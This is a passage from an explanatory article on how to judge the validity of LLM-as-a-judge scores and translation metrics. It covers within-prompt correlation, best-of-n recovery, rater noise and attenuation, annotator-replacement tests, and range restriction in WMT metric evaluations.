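The within-prompt correlation is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. In the example it is −1, but its weight is only 0.04. Difficulty is the most obvious reason prompt averages differ, but anything that shifts the scores of all the answers to a prompt has the same effect, such as a topic on which every answer is long.

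### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection depends only on the within-prompt part, because the system only compares answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the consequences on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Two answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a much larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release and did not explain how they were produced, so the results may not show how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

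The overall correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt part of the formula above therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. If the judge had ordered the four answers to every prompt at random, its overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

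To measure how useful the judge is for selection, Landesberg calculates recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge delivers:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval, 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

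In an idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt is normally distributed and the judge's score correlates with it at ρ. The answer with the highest judge score is then, on average, ρ times as far above the mean as the best answer. A correlation of 0.27 would give a recovery of 27%, somewhat more than the judge achieved.

Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties. Although the scale ran from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It tied 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the system had to choose between them at random. If four answers deserve 90, 70, 69 and 68 and the judge gives all of them 85, a random pick deserves about 74 on average, compared with 90 for the best answer.

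One remedy is pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference scores favoured one answer, the judge now nearly always made a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were right. So GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when it had scored them the same. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier for both methods.

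The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test of choosing among four answers, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with pairwise judging. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times as high as in the main study, so the two tests differ in more than the method of judging. A team would have to try both methods on its own task.

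Landesberg repeated the main comparison with five other judges on about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is within 6 points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the idealised case predicts. The overall correlation is higher than both in all five rows. It can still help in choosing between these judges, because it ranks them in the same order as recovery does, but it overstates what each can do.

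The size of the overstatement depends on the data. Landesberg also tested a judge on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where the reference was whether the answer was correct. Only 30% of the variance in that reference lay between prompts, and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, with recovery of 30%. In the main study, adding the deliberately unhelpful answer to the four similar answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge had become no better at choosing between the similar answers.

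Best-of-n systems usually draw all their answers from a single model. A pilot that did this used four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts, but someone who saw only the high overall correlation would have had no reason to expect recovery to be so low.

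Converting the judge's scores to the gold scale afterwards can't solve the problem, because any conversion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer on top. Across the five judges in the table, such a conversion raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### Agreement rates and matching scores

Selecting among responses to the same prompt requires only that the judge rank them in the right order. When the score itself matters, as when a company reports the share of correct answers, the judge must give the same verdict or score as the experts.

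The best-known figure of this kind is GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters on MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues summarised in 2023 as over 80%. Two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 85% covers 859 of 1,343 votes, because it excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. With these included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. An overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons, much as an overall correlation depends on the mix of prompts.

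In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) argued for a second test after correlation. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and 54 language models did the same. A model passed the first test if its scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human scores. The second test compared the model's average kappa with the three people to the kappas among those people, which averaged 0.80. A model passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average.

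Of the 54 models, 36 passed on correlation, and 27 of those also passed on kappa. The paper concludes that correlation alone is insufficient. Judge P's perfect correlation showed that this is true in principle.

The data support the conclusion less well. The nine models that failed the second test were the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 models without using kappa. The kappa threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would have let 33 models pass. One model failed with a kappa of 0.754 while another passed with 0.753, because the method recalculates the human baseline for each model.

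A high correlation is much weaker evidence of matching scores in essay grading, where graders can differ widely in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human graders on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below. The judges also compressed the scale, giving the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. A correlation would not show the differences in strictness or most of the compression, but either could decide whether a student reaches a university's minimum score.

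### Finding the answers a judge gets wrong

If a judge is reliable on most single answers, a team could let it decide those and send the rest to experts, but the team would need a way to recognise the doubtful cases.

One rule is to consult experts when the judge's top two scores are close. Landesberg simulated this rule by checking a quarter of the prompts, using the reference scores in place of experts. It achieved only 5% of the possible improvement over choosing prompts at random. The top two scores were nearly always identical, so the gap between them was almost useless for choosing prompts. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score and checking the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26%, even though the intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

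Human intuition about which cases are difficult doesn't help much either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small LLM judges on 1,600 news summaries. Human and LLM estimates of each summary's quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers then predicted each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect under review, and treated a case as hard to judge if the actual ratings were far from the predictions. Difficulty for people and difficulty for LLM judges correlated at only 0.15.

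The LLM judges and people tended to find different criteria hard, where "hard" means above the median difficulty for that group. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source article was hard for the LLM judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the LLM judges in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. A team that sends experts only the cases that people find difficult would therefore miss many of the factual errors that such judges overlook. The largest judge in the study had 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may have different weaknesses. But when the researchers kept only the larger judges and the expert raters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69 while that for difficulty was still only 0.09.

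### When disagreement on single items is harmless

Disagreement on single items doesn't change a ranking if the errors affect all models alike and each average includes enough items. Suppose a judge passes 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, so it disagrees with the experts on 30% of answers. If 70% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new model's are good, the judge passes 58% of the old model's answers and 54% of the new model's, which puts the models in the right order. But the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes about six times as many answers.

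Now suppose the new model writes so confidently that the judge passes 45% of its bad answers instead of 30%. The new model's pass rate rises to 60%, and it overtakes the better model. The judge's agreement with the experts across both models falls only from 70% to 67%, a drop few people would notice. To detect the change in ranking, a team has to compare the judge's errors on each model separately.

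Sample size matters just as much. In the running example with 1,000 answers per model, item noise adds an error of about 1.8 points to the gap between two models (40 × √(2/1,000)), less than the 4.2 points that bias typically adds (3 × √2). But evaluators often break results down by topic, and a topic may have only 20 questions. With the same T, B and S, the judge's correlation with the models' true scores on such a topic is 10/√(100 + 9 + 80), or 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the full set of questions.

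## Errors in the gold standard

The calculations so far have mostly treated the experts' scores as correct. But two doctors often rate the same answer differently, and sometimes a whole panel is wrong. Random errors in the experts' scores make a good proxy look worse than it is, while errors that the experts share with the proxy make it look better.

### How noise limits a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that is not due to noise. Suppose the true quality of medical answers has a standard deviation of 16 points, and each doctor's rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points. The variance of one doctor's ratings is 16² + 12², or 400, of which 256 comes from quality. The reliability of one doctor's ratings is therefore 256/400, or 0.64.

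Nobody can observe true quality directly, but a second doctor can rate the same answers independently. The two sets of ratings have only the true quality in common, so the correlation between them is also 256/400. In this simple case, the correlation between two raters estimates the reliability of a single rater.

Random errors increase the variance of a set of scores but leave its covariance with other scores unchanged. They therefore weaken every correlation, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

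observed r = true r × √(proxy reliability × gold reliability)

The true r is the correlation the two measurements would have without noise. A judge that gave every answer the score it deserved would have a true r of 1 and a reliability of 1, but its correlation with one doctor would be √0.64, or 0.8. No judge can exceed 0.8 here unless its errors correlate with the doctor's. If the judge's scores had a reliability of 0.81, the limit would fall to 0.72.

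Averaging several doctors' ratings raises the limit. With four doctors per answer, the variance of the noise falls from 144 to 36, which raises the reliability to 256/292, or 0.88, and the limit to 0.94. Averaging over answers also reduces the noise. In the medical example, 200 ratings per model reduce a 12-point random error to about 0.85 points, so disagreement between doctors can't explain a low model-level correlation unless the models are nearly equal in quality.

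### When a correction is legitimate

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the gold standard's reliability estimates the correlation with a noise-free gold standard. If the judge's correlation with one doctor is 0.72 and the reliability of a single doctor's ratings is 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9. This is a fair estimate of how closely the judge tracks the quality that the doctors are trying to rate.

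The correction assumes that the doctors' errors are random and unrelated to the judge's. The reliability estimate must also come from independent ratings of the same kind of items. If the doctors discussed the answers before rating them, their agreement overstates their reliability. Correcting for the judge's noise as well is usually wrong, because the team will be using the judge's actual scores, which include that noise.

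Correcting a correlation for errors in the gold standard is unreliable with small samples, because the correction depends on an estimate of the gold standard's reliability. An observed correlation of 0.6 is corrected to 0.85 if the estimated reliability is 0.5, but to an impossible 1.01 if the estimate is 0.35. A careful report therefore also gives the uncorrected correlation, with confidence intervals for both.

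Noise in the gold standard sometimes explains almost none of a low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small LLM judges score 300 answers from a very weak language model. The average correlation between two people was 0.967, which is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers, and the reliability of their average was 0.996. The judges' correlations with that average were only 0.275 and 0.340, and correcting for human noise barely changes them. One judge gave exactly the same score in all three runs on 97% of answers and the other on 92%, so the cause wasn't random variation in the judges' scores either, but a consistent difference between what the judges and the people measured.

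### The argument from human agreement

Many researchers argue that an automated judge can replace people if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. The comparison of GPT-4 with human voters on MT-Bench is the best-known example. The argument needs a fair comparison, but researchers often compare the judge with the average of several people's ratings and each person with only one other person. An average contains less noise than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with.

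If the correlation between any two raters is ρ, the correlation between one rater and the average of k others is:

ρ × √k / √[1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With ρ = 0.5 and k = 16, this is 2/√8.5, or about 0.69. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 exceeds 0.5 but does worse than one more human rater would. The table shows how this threshold rises with the number of raters when ρ is 0.5.

| Raters in the average | Expected correlation for one more human | Expected correlation for a perfect judge |
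|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) makes the unequal comparison. Sixteen managers and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated AI-written business decisions for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judge's Spearman correlation with the managers' average rating was 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper takes the difference as evidence that the judge follows expert opinion better than the experts follow one another.

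By the formula above, one manager's correlation with the average of the others would be about 0.34, so the judge passes the fair test too. A perfect judge would reach about 0.87. Both figures are approximate because the formula assumes that all pairs of managers agree equally well. But the judge's scores averaged 3.53, compared with 4.58 for the managers, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' average. The judge might be adequate for ranking decisions, but not for deciding whether they are good enough. The managers' low agreement may also be weak evidence about their judgment, because their averages were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure.

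Even after a fair comparison, a judge that matches one human rater can replace only that one rater, and many gold standards use a panel. If the correlation between raters is ρ = 0.5, one rater correlates with true quality at 0.71 and a three-person average at 0.87. Asking the judge three times won't close this gap if it makes the same mistakes every time, as Tiwari's judges mostly did.

The same calculation can be done for verdicts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without being told who had produced them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. An automated grader trained to make the same comparisons agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

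Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and the graders make independent errors. For two experts to agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. The automated grader must then be right about 75% of the time, so the 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to nearly 8 points in accuracy. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute and still recommend human experts.

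A judge can also agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other, yet make a different pattern of errors. Suppose models A and B each write 100 answers, and 70 of A's and 60 of B's are good. Each human rater gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, so two raters agree 82% of the time. The judge is also wrong on 10% of the answers, but all 20 of its errors are bad answers from B that it passes. It agrees with each human 82% of the time too. On average, the humans pass 66 answers from A and 58 from B. The judge passes 70 from A and 80 from B, so it ranks the worse model first.

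### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a fairer procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

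For example, suppose three doctors rate an answer 60, 70 and 80, and the judge rates it 72. The first doctor's rating is typically 15.8 points from the other two doctors' ratings (the root mean squared difference), and the judge's is 5.8 points from those same two, so the judge wins. The second doctor's rating is 10.0 points from the other two doctors' ratings and the judge's is 10.2, so the doctor wins narrowly.

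The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge, so ties count towards both. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for every person, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

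Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. With simple instructions, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. With better prompts, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had become known as a judge. That failure doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts, because the MT-Bench data had only about two votes per comparison. When the remaining raters are few or inconsistent, it is hard to tell from the test whether the model or the left-out expert is closer to them.

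The allowance also makes passing the test weaker evidence than it seems. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. If an expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% of items, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the judge can still pass if the test includes enough items. The test is therefore most lenient when the judge is compared with experts, whose judgment is most valuable, so a team making a high-stakes decision should choose a smaller allowance.

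The original test needs the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement (1 − alpha) is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

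Of 201 combinations of 18 language models and 20 datasets, 71 passed, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, although agreement among people there was 0.90. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model's label raised agreement, so the model was closer to the common view than a typical person was.

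One dataset, of small photographs, also had correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks accurate judges. Humans were 94% accurate on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

When people barely agree, a judge that guesses at random can pass the test. Suppose alpha among three people is 0.05. Replacing one person's labels with random ones leaves only one of the three pairs with any real agreement, so alpha falls to about 0.017. That loss of 0.033 is well below the permitted 0.095. Omar and colleagues saw random judges pass in simulations when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

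Both versions compare the judge with a single rater on a mixed set of items, so neither would reliably catch the judge that passed 20 bad answers from model B.

### A comparison with non-experts

In the RAND study of automated graders, Dev and colleagues compared accuracy as well as cost. They tested five ways of instructing a language model, with five models, on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 responses to harmful requests, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the experts' grading instructions, worked best overall.

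The report's headline figure is that this method's error is 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of weaker automated graders. The table shows the remaining error, measured as the average distance from the expert grade as a percentage of the scale.

| Work graded | GPT-4.1, single prompt | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | |
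| DNA orders | 3.8% | |

Three administrative assistants graded 141 of the essays between them, and three research assistants each graded all the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was lower than the assistants' by 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology. Only the essay result was statistically significant, and even that is preliminary, because they calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences above 3.5 points on essays and 8 points on biology.

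The results support using GPT-4.1 in place of similar assistants. They don't show that it can replace the experts, because the study didn't measure how much the experts' grades would have differed from each other. If experts typically differ by 12% of the scale, GPT-4.1's error on biology is about as low as anyone could expect, but if they differ by 4%, that error is large. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong expert labels and ambiguous questions may account for some of the remaining error.

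### Errors that people and judges share

Attenuation comes from random errors. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish these from systematic errors, which make a measurement invalid even if it is consistent. A systematic error raises the correlation if the judge shares it, as when the doctors and the judge in the earlier example both favoured long answers.

Suppose that quality and length are unrelated, and that each has a standard deviation of 10 points in its effect on the doctors' scores. The doctors' score is quality plus length, and the judge's score is half of quality plus length. Then:

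- the covariance between the two scores is 50 + 100, or 150
- the variance is 200 for the doctors and 125 for the judge
- the correlation is 150/√(200 × 125), or 0.95

This is the same figure that seemed to justify replacing the doctors in the first example, but the judge's correlation with quality is only 0.45, while the doctors' is 0.71. If the doctors all share the preference for length and make no random errors, they agree perfectly, so their reliability is 1 and the attenuation formula doesn't reveal a problem. If they also make random errors, correcting for those errors raises a figure that was already too high.

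A partial check is to remove the effect of a suspected feature and recalculate the correlation. Tiwari did this for length, and the two judges' correlations with people changed only from 0.275 to 0.265 and from 0.340 to 0.364, so length explained little of their agreement with people. A more direct check is to lengthen some answers without adding content and see whether the scores rise. Both checks work only for features someone has thought of. Tiwari's judges also correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people, which suggests that they shared errors of their own. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

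The gold standard can contain preferences that its designers didn't want. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files that experts compared. They warn, however, that experts may still have recognised some models by their style, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An automated grader trained to imitate those experts could learn any preference that resulted from recognising a model.

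Vague criteria create similar problems. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how studies of LLM judges measured the "fluency" of summaries in SummEval. The human raters were instructed to consider grammar and the quality of individual sentences, and they compared five summaries at a time, scoring each from 1 to 5. One later study used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, while another gave no definition. A high correlation in such a study might mean that the judge and the humans agree about fluency, or only that both gave higher scores to better summaries in general.

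Omar and colleagues describe shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. When they simulated it, the test still accepted fewer than 5% of judges that were worse than people, but nobody knows whether real shared biases resemble the simulated ones. The strongest evidence comes from outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a diagnosis proves correct.

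### When the proxy is right and the gold standard is wrong

Disagreement with experts can also mean that the experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues concluded that the best agents can accurately carry out the concrete calculations this research requires. When such an agent disagrees with the human solution to a problem, the human solution may be wrong.

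A few errors in the reference answers can reverse a ranking of strong models. Suppose 3 of 50 reference answers are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 47, while a model that gives the same three wrong answers and solves the rest scores 50. The effect is negligible when models solve 10 of the 50 problems, but it can decide the order when they solve nearly all of them.

Mistakes in reference answers are common enough that physicists have audited whole benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists examined answers that had been marked wrong and determined whether each was due to a faulty question or reference solution, a grading mistake, or a real mistake by the model. They removed the faulty questions from four benchmarks and, in two others, repaired them where they could, for example by adding a missing condition. After these corrections,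 the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated. However, this kind of audit can only raise scores, because it doesn't examine wrong answers that match a wrong reference solution.

The same problem affects the validation of a judge. Suppose experts give the right verdict on 90% of answers and a judge on 95%, with independent errors. They agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86% of answers. A second judge that copies every expert verdict, mistakes included, agrees with the experts on 100% of answers but is right on only 90%, so choosing the judge with the higher agreement would mean choosing the less accurate one.

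To find out whether the judge or the experts are right when they disagree, a team can give a sample of the disagreements to a new expert, who sees both verdicts and the reasons for them but not which came from the judge. The sample should also include some cases where the judge and experts agreed, because mistakes they share appear only in those cases. In the example above, the first judge is right and the original experts are wrong on 0.095 of all answers, and the reverse is true on 0.045, so the new expert should side with the judge in about two-thirds of the disagreements. This works only if the new expert can recognise the correct answer, which becomes harder when the models' answers draw on knowledge that the people checking them lack.

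## How the spread of ability among models inflates a correlation

Even with a flawless gold standard, a correlation depends on how much the models in the checking set differ in quality. A judge that often misranks two good models can still rank a good model above a terrible one, so adding a few terrible models to the checking set raises the correlation without improving the judge. The correlation falls when a team uses the judge on models of similar quality, which are usually the ones the team needs to compare. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

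### The range restriction formula

In the running example, the standard deviation was 10 points for the models' true scores and 3 points for the judge's biases. With unlimited answers per model, the correlation was 10/√(10² + 3²), or 0.958. If a team uses the same judge on a shortlist of strong models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the biases are as large as before, so the correlation is 2/√(2² + 3²), or 0.555.

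The same result follows from the old correlation and the change in spread, even if nobody knows the size of the biases. Since r² is the share of the variance in the proxy scores that follows the gold scores and 1 − r² is the share that is error, r²/(1 − r²) is the ratio of signal to error. If the spread of the gold scores changes by a factor u and the error stays the same, this ratio changes by a factor u²:

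r'²/(1 − r'²) = u² × r²/(1 − r²)

Solving for the new correlation, r', gives:

r' = ur / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

In the example, u is 2/10, or 0.2, and r' is 0.1916/√0.1193, or 0.555 again. The table applies the formula to other correlations.

| Correlation on the checking set | After the spread halves | After the spread falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
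| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The formula assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with the gold score and that the error is equally large over the whole range. If a judge gives nearly the same high score to every strong model, the relationship flattens at the top, and the correlation among those models is lower than the formula predicts. The formula can also predict too low a correlation. Two versions of one model probably share most of their bias, so the error in comparing them may be much smaller than 3 points.

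### The chance of ranking two models wrongly

For a choice between two models, the probability of a mistake is more useful than a correlation. A large enough difference in bias reverses their order. If the two biases are independent and normally distributed, this difference has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.24 points. With B for the standard deviation of the biases, the probability is:

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap / (B√2))

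Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The last column of the table multiplies the chance of a mistake by the gap, which gives the average loss in quality from letting the judge choose.

| True gap between the models | Chance of the wrong order | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 0.41 points |
| 2 points | 32% | 0.64 points |
| 3 points | 24% | 0.72 points |
| 5 points | 12% | 0.60 points |
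| 7 points | 5% | 0.35 points |
| 10 points | 1% | 0.09 points |

These probabilities don't depend on which other models are in the checking set, but the mix of large and small gaps does. If true scores are also normally distributed, the share of all pairs in the wrong order is arccos(r)/π, which is 9% for the original set and 31% for the shortlist.

### Outliers in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem before LLM judges existed. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest for metrics, which are programs that score translations in place of human raters. From 2014 the organisers ranked metrics by their Pearson correlation with human scores across translation systems. In 2019 they found that the leading metrics correlated very highly with human scores across all systems, but that for 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation fell towards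 zero or below when they kept only the best four systems.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 data. Two of the 22 English to German systems had human scores far from the rest. The table shows each metric's correlation with the human scores, both including and excluding those two systems. BLEU, the most widely used metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Of the six metrics, only YiSi-2 uses no reference and instead compares the translation with the source text.

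| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Formula with u = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

The last column applies the range restriction formula. The paper doesn't give the change in spread, so 0.36 is a value chosen to fit the first five metrics. One value fits all five, which suggests that they lost correlation because the range narrowed and were about as accurate on the remaining systems as before. YiSi-2, by contrast, gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the others had no relation to human judgment. A reader who saw only the correlations of 0.92 for YiSi-2 and 0.97 for BLEU would have thought YiSi-2 slightly worse.

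The wide range of system quality also made the better metrics look more alike. BLEU's correlation is 0.02 lower than ESIM's with all 22 systems and 0.12 lower without the outliers.

An outlier can also lower a correlation. In Gujarati to English, most metrics overrated one unusual system, and removing it raised ESIM's correlation from 0.88 to 0.99. But this also hides a real error by the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues don't want researchers to report only the correlation without outliers. Their rule finds outliers from human scores alone, because a disagreement between a metric and people about a system is evidence about the metric. They measure each system's distance from the median human score, divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and remove the system if the result is above 2.5.

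They also doubted that metrics become less accurate on strong systems. They computed the correlation for each group of four adjacent systems in the ranking, and it varied widely at every level of quality. In German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the systems ranked first to fourth and 1 for those ranked second to fifth, although the two groups share three systems. The low correlations among the best systems could therefore have come from comparing a few systems of nearly equal quality.

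### The move to pairwise accuracy

Researchers mostly used BLEU to decide whether a new system was better than an old one, so Mathur and colleagues also examined pairs of systems. In half of the pairs whose BLEU difference was not statistically significant, human raters still found one system significantly better. Raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs whose BLEU difference was significant but below 3 points, and in about a quarter of those with a difference between 3 and 5 points. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because there were too few human ratings to detect a small but real difference. Published papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points. Mathur and colleagues concluded that small changes in a metric should never be the only basis for an important claim.

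WMT later changed how it ranks metrics. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), researchers introduced pairwise accuracy in 2021, which is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. An outlier has less influence on pairwise accuracy than on Pearson's r, however extreme its score. In the English–German data, the two outliers appear in only 41 of the 231 pairs.

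Pairwise accuracy counts a metric's ranking of each pair of systems as either right or wrong, even when people can barely tell the two systems apart. WMT's 2024 contest therefore adopted soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair, the organisers use a significance test to turn the human scores into a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly they favour the first system, and do the same with the metric's scores. The credit for the pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between these numbers. If the human number is 0.55 and the metric's is 0.45, the credit is 0.90, although the metric ranks the two systems in the wrong order. If the numbers are 0.99 and 0.45, the credit is 0.46.

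In the latest contest, which ended in October 2026, the gold standard was a score from 0 to 100 that annotators gave each translation after marking its errors, with three systems' translations on the screen at once (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces some of the results. The language model Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best soft pairwise accuracy, 0.924. chrF, a simple metric from 2015 that counts shared character sequences, reached 0.890, and the neural metric COMET22 reached 0.862.

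The differences were larger on single segments, which are short passages of text. For these, WMT uses Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced. It correlates the differences between the scores of translations of the same segment, so variation in segment difficulty can't inflate it, much as a within-prompt correlation removes the effect of prompt difficulty. Gemini scored 0.736, COMET22 0.610 and chrF 0.601. A team that looked only at the results for whole systems could easily conclude that chrF is almost as good as Gemini.

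Neither kind of pairwise accuracy removes the effect of spread. In the running example, the same judge has a pairwise accuracy of 91% on the original models and 69% on the shortlist.

### Close comparisons among current models

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) combine models' scores on many general AI benchmarks into one ranking, then test whether it predicts the order of models on a benchmark they left out. The combined ranking is the proxy, and the left-out benchmark is the gold standard.

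The predictions are good over a wide range of models. On scores reported by developers, the average Spearman correlation was 0.80 in one group of models and 0.84 in another. On 605 model configurations tested by the company Artificial Analysis, a version of the method adapted to each left-out benchmark reached 0.90. If scores are normally distributed, correlations from 0.80 to 0.90 mean that the predictions put about 80% to 86% of model pairs in the right order.

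Lin and Lin tested close comparisons using scores from November 18, 2026. They took the 19 models released since the start of October, kept the upper half, and compared only models within three places of each other, which gave 209 comparisons across nine left-out benchmarks. A ranking from four other benchmarks predicted the order correctly 68.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Using all eight other benchmarks raised the accuracy to 70.6% with equal weights and 71.1% with Lin and Lin's weights.

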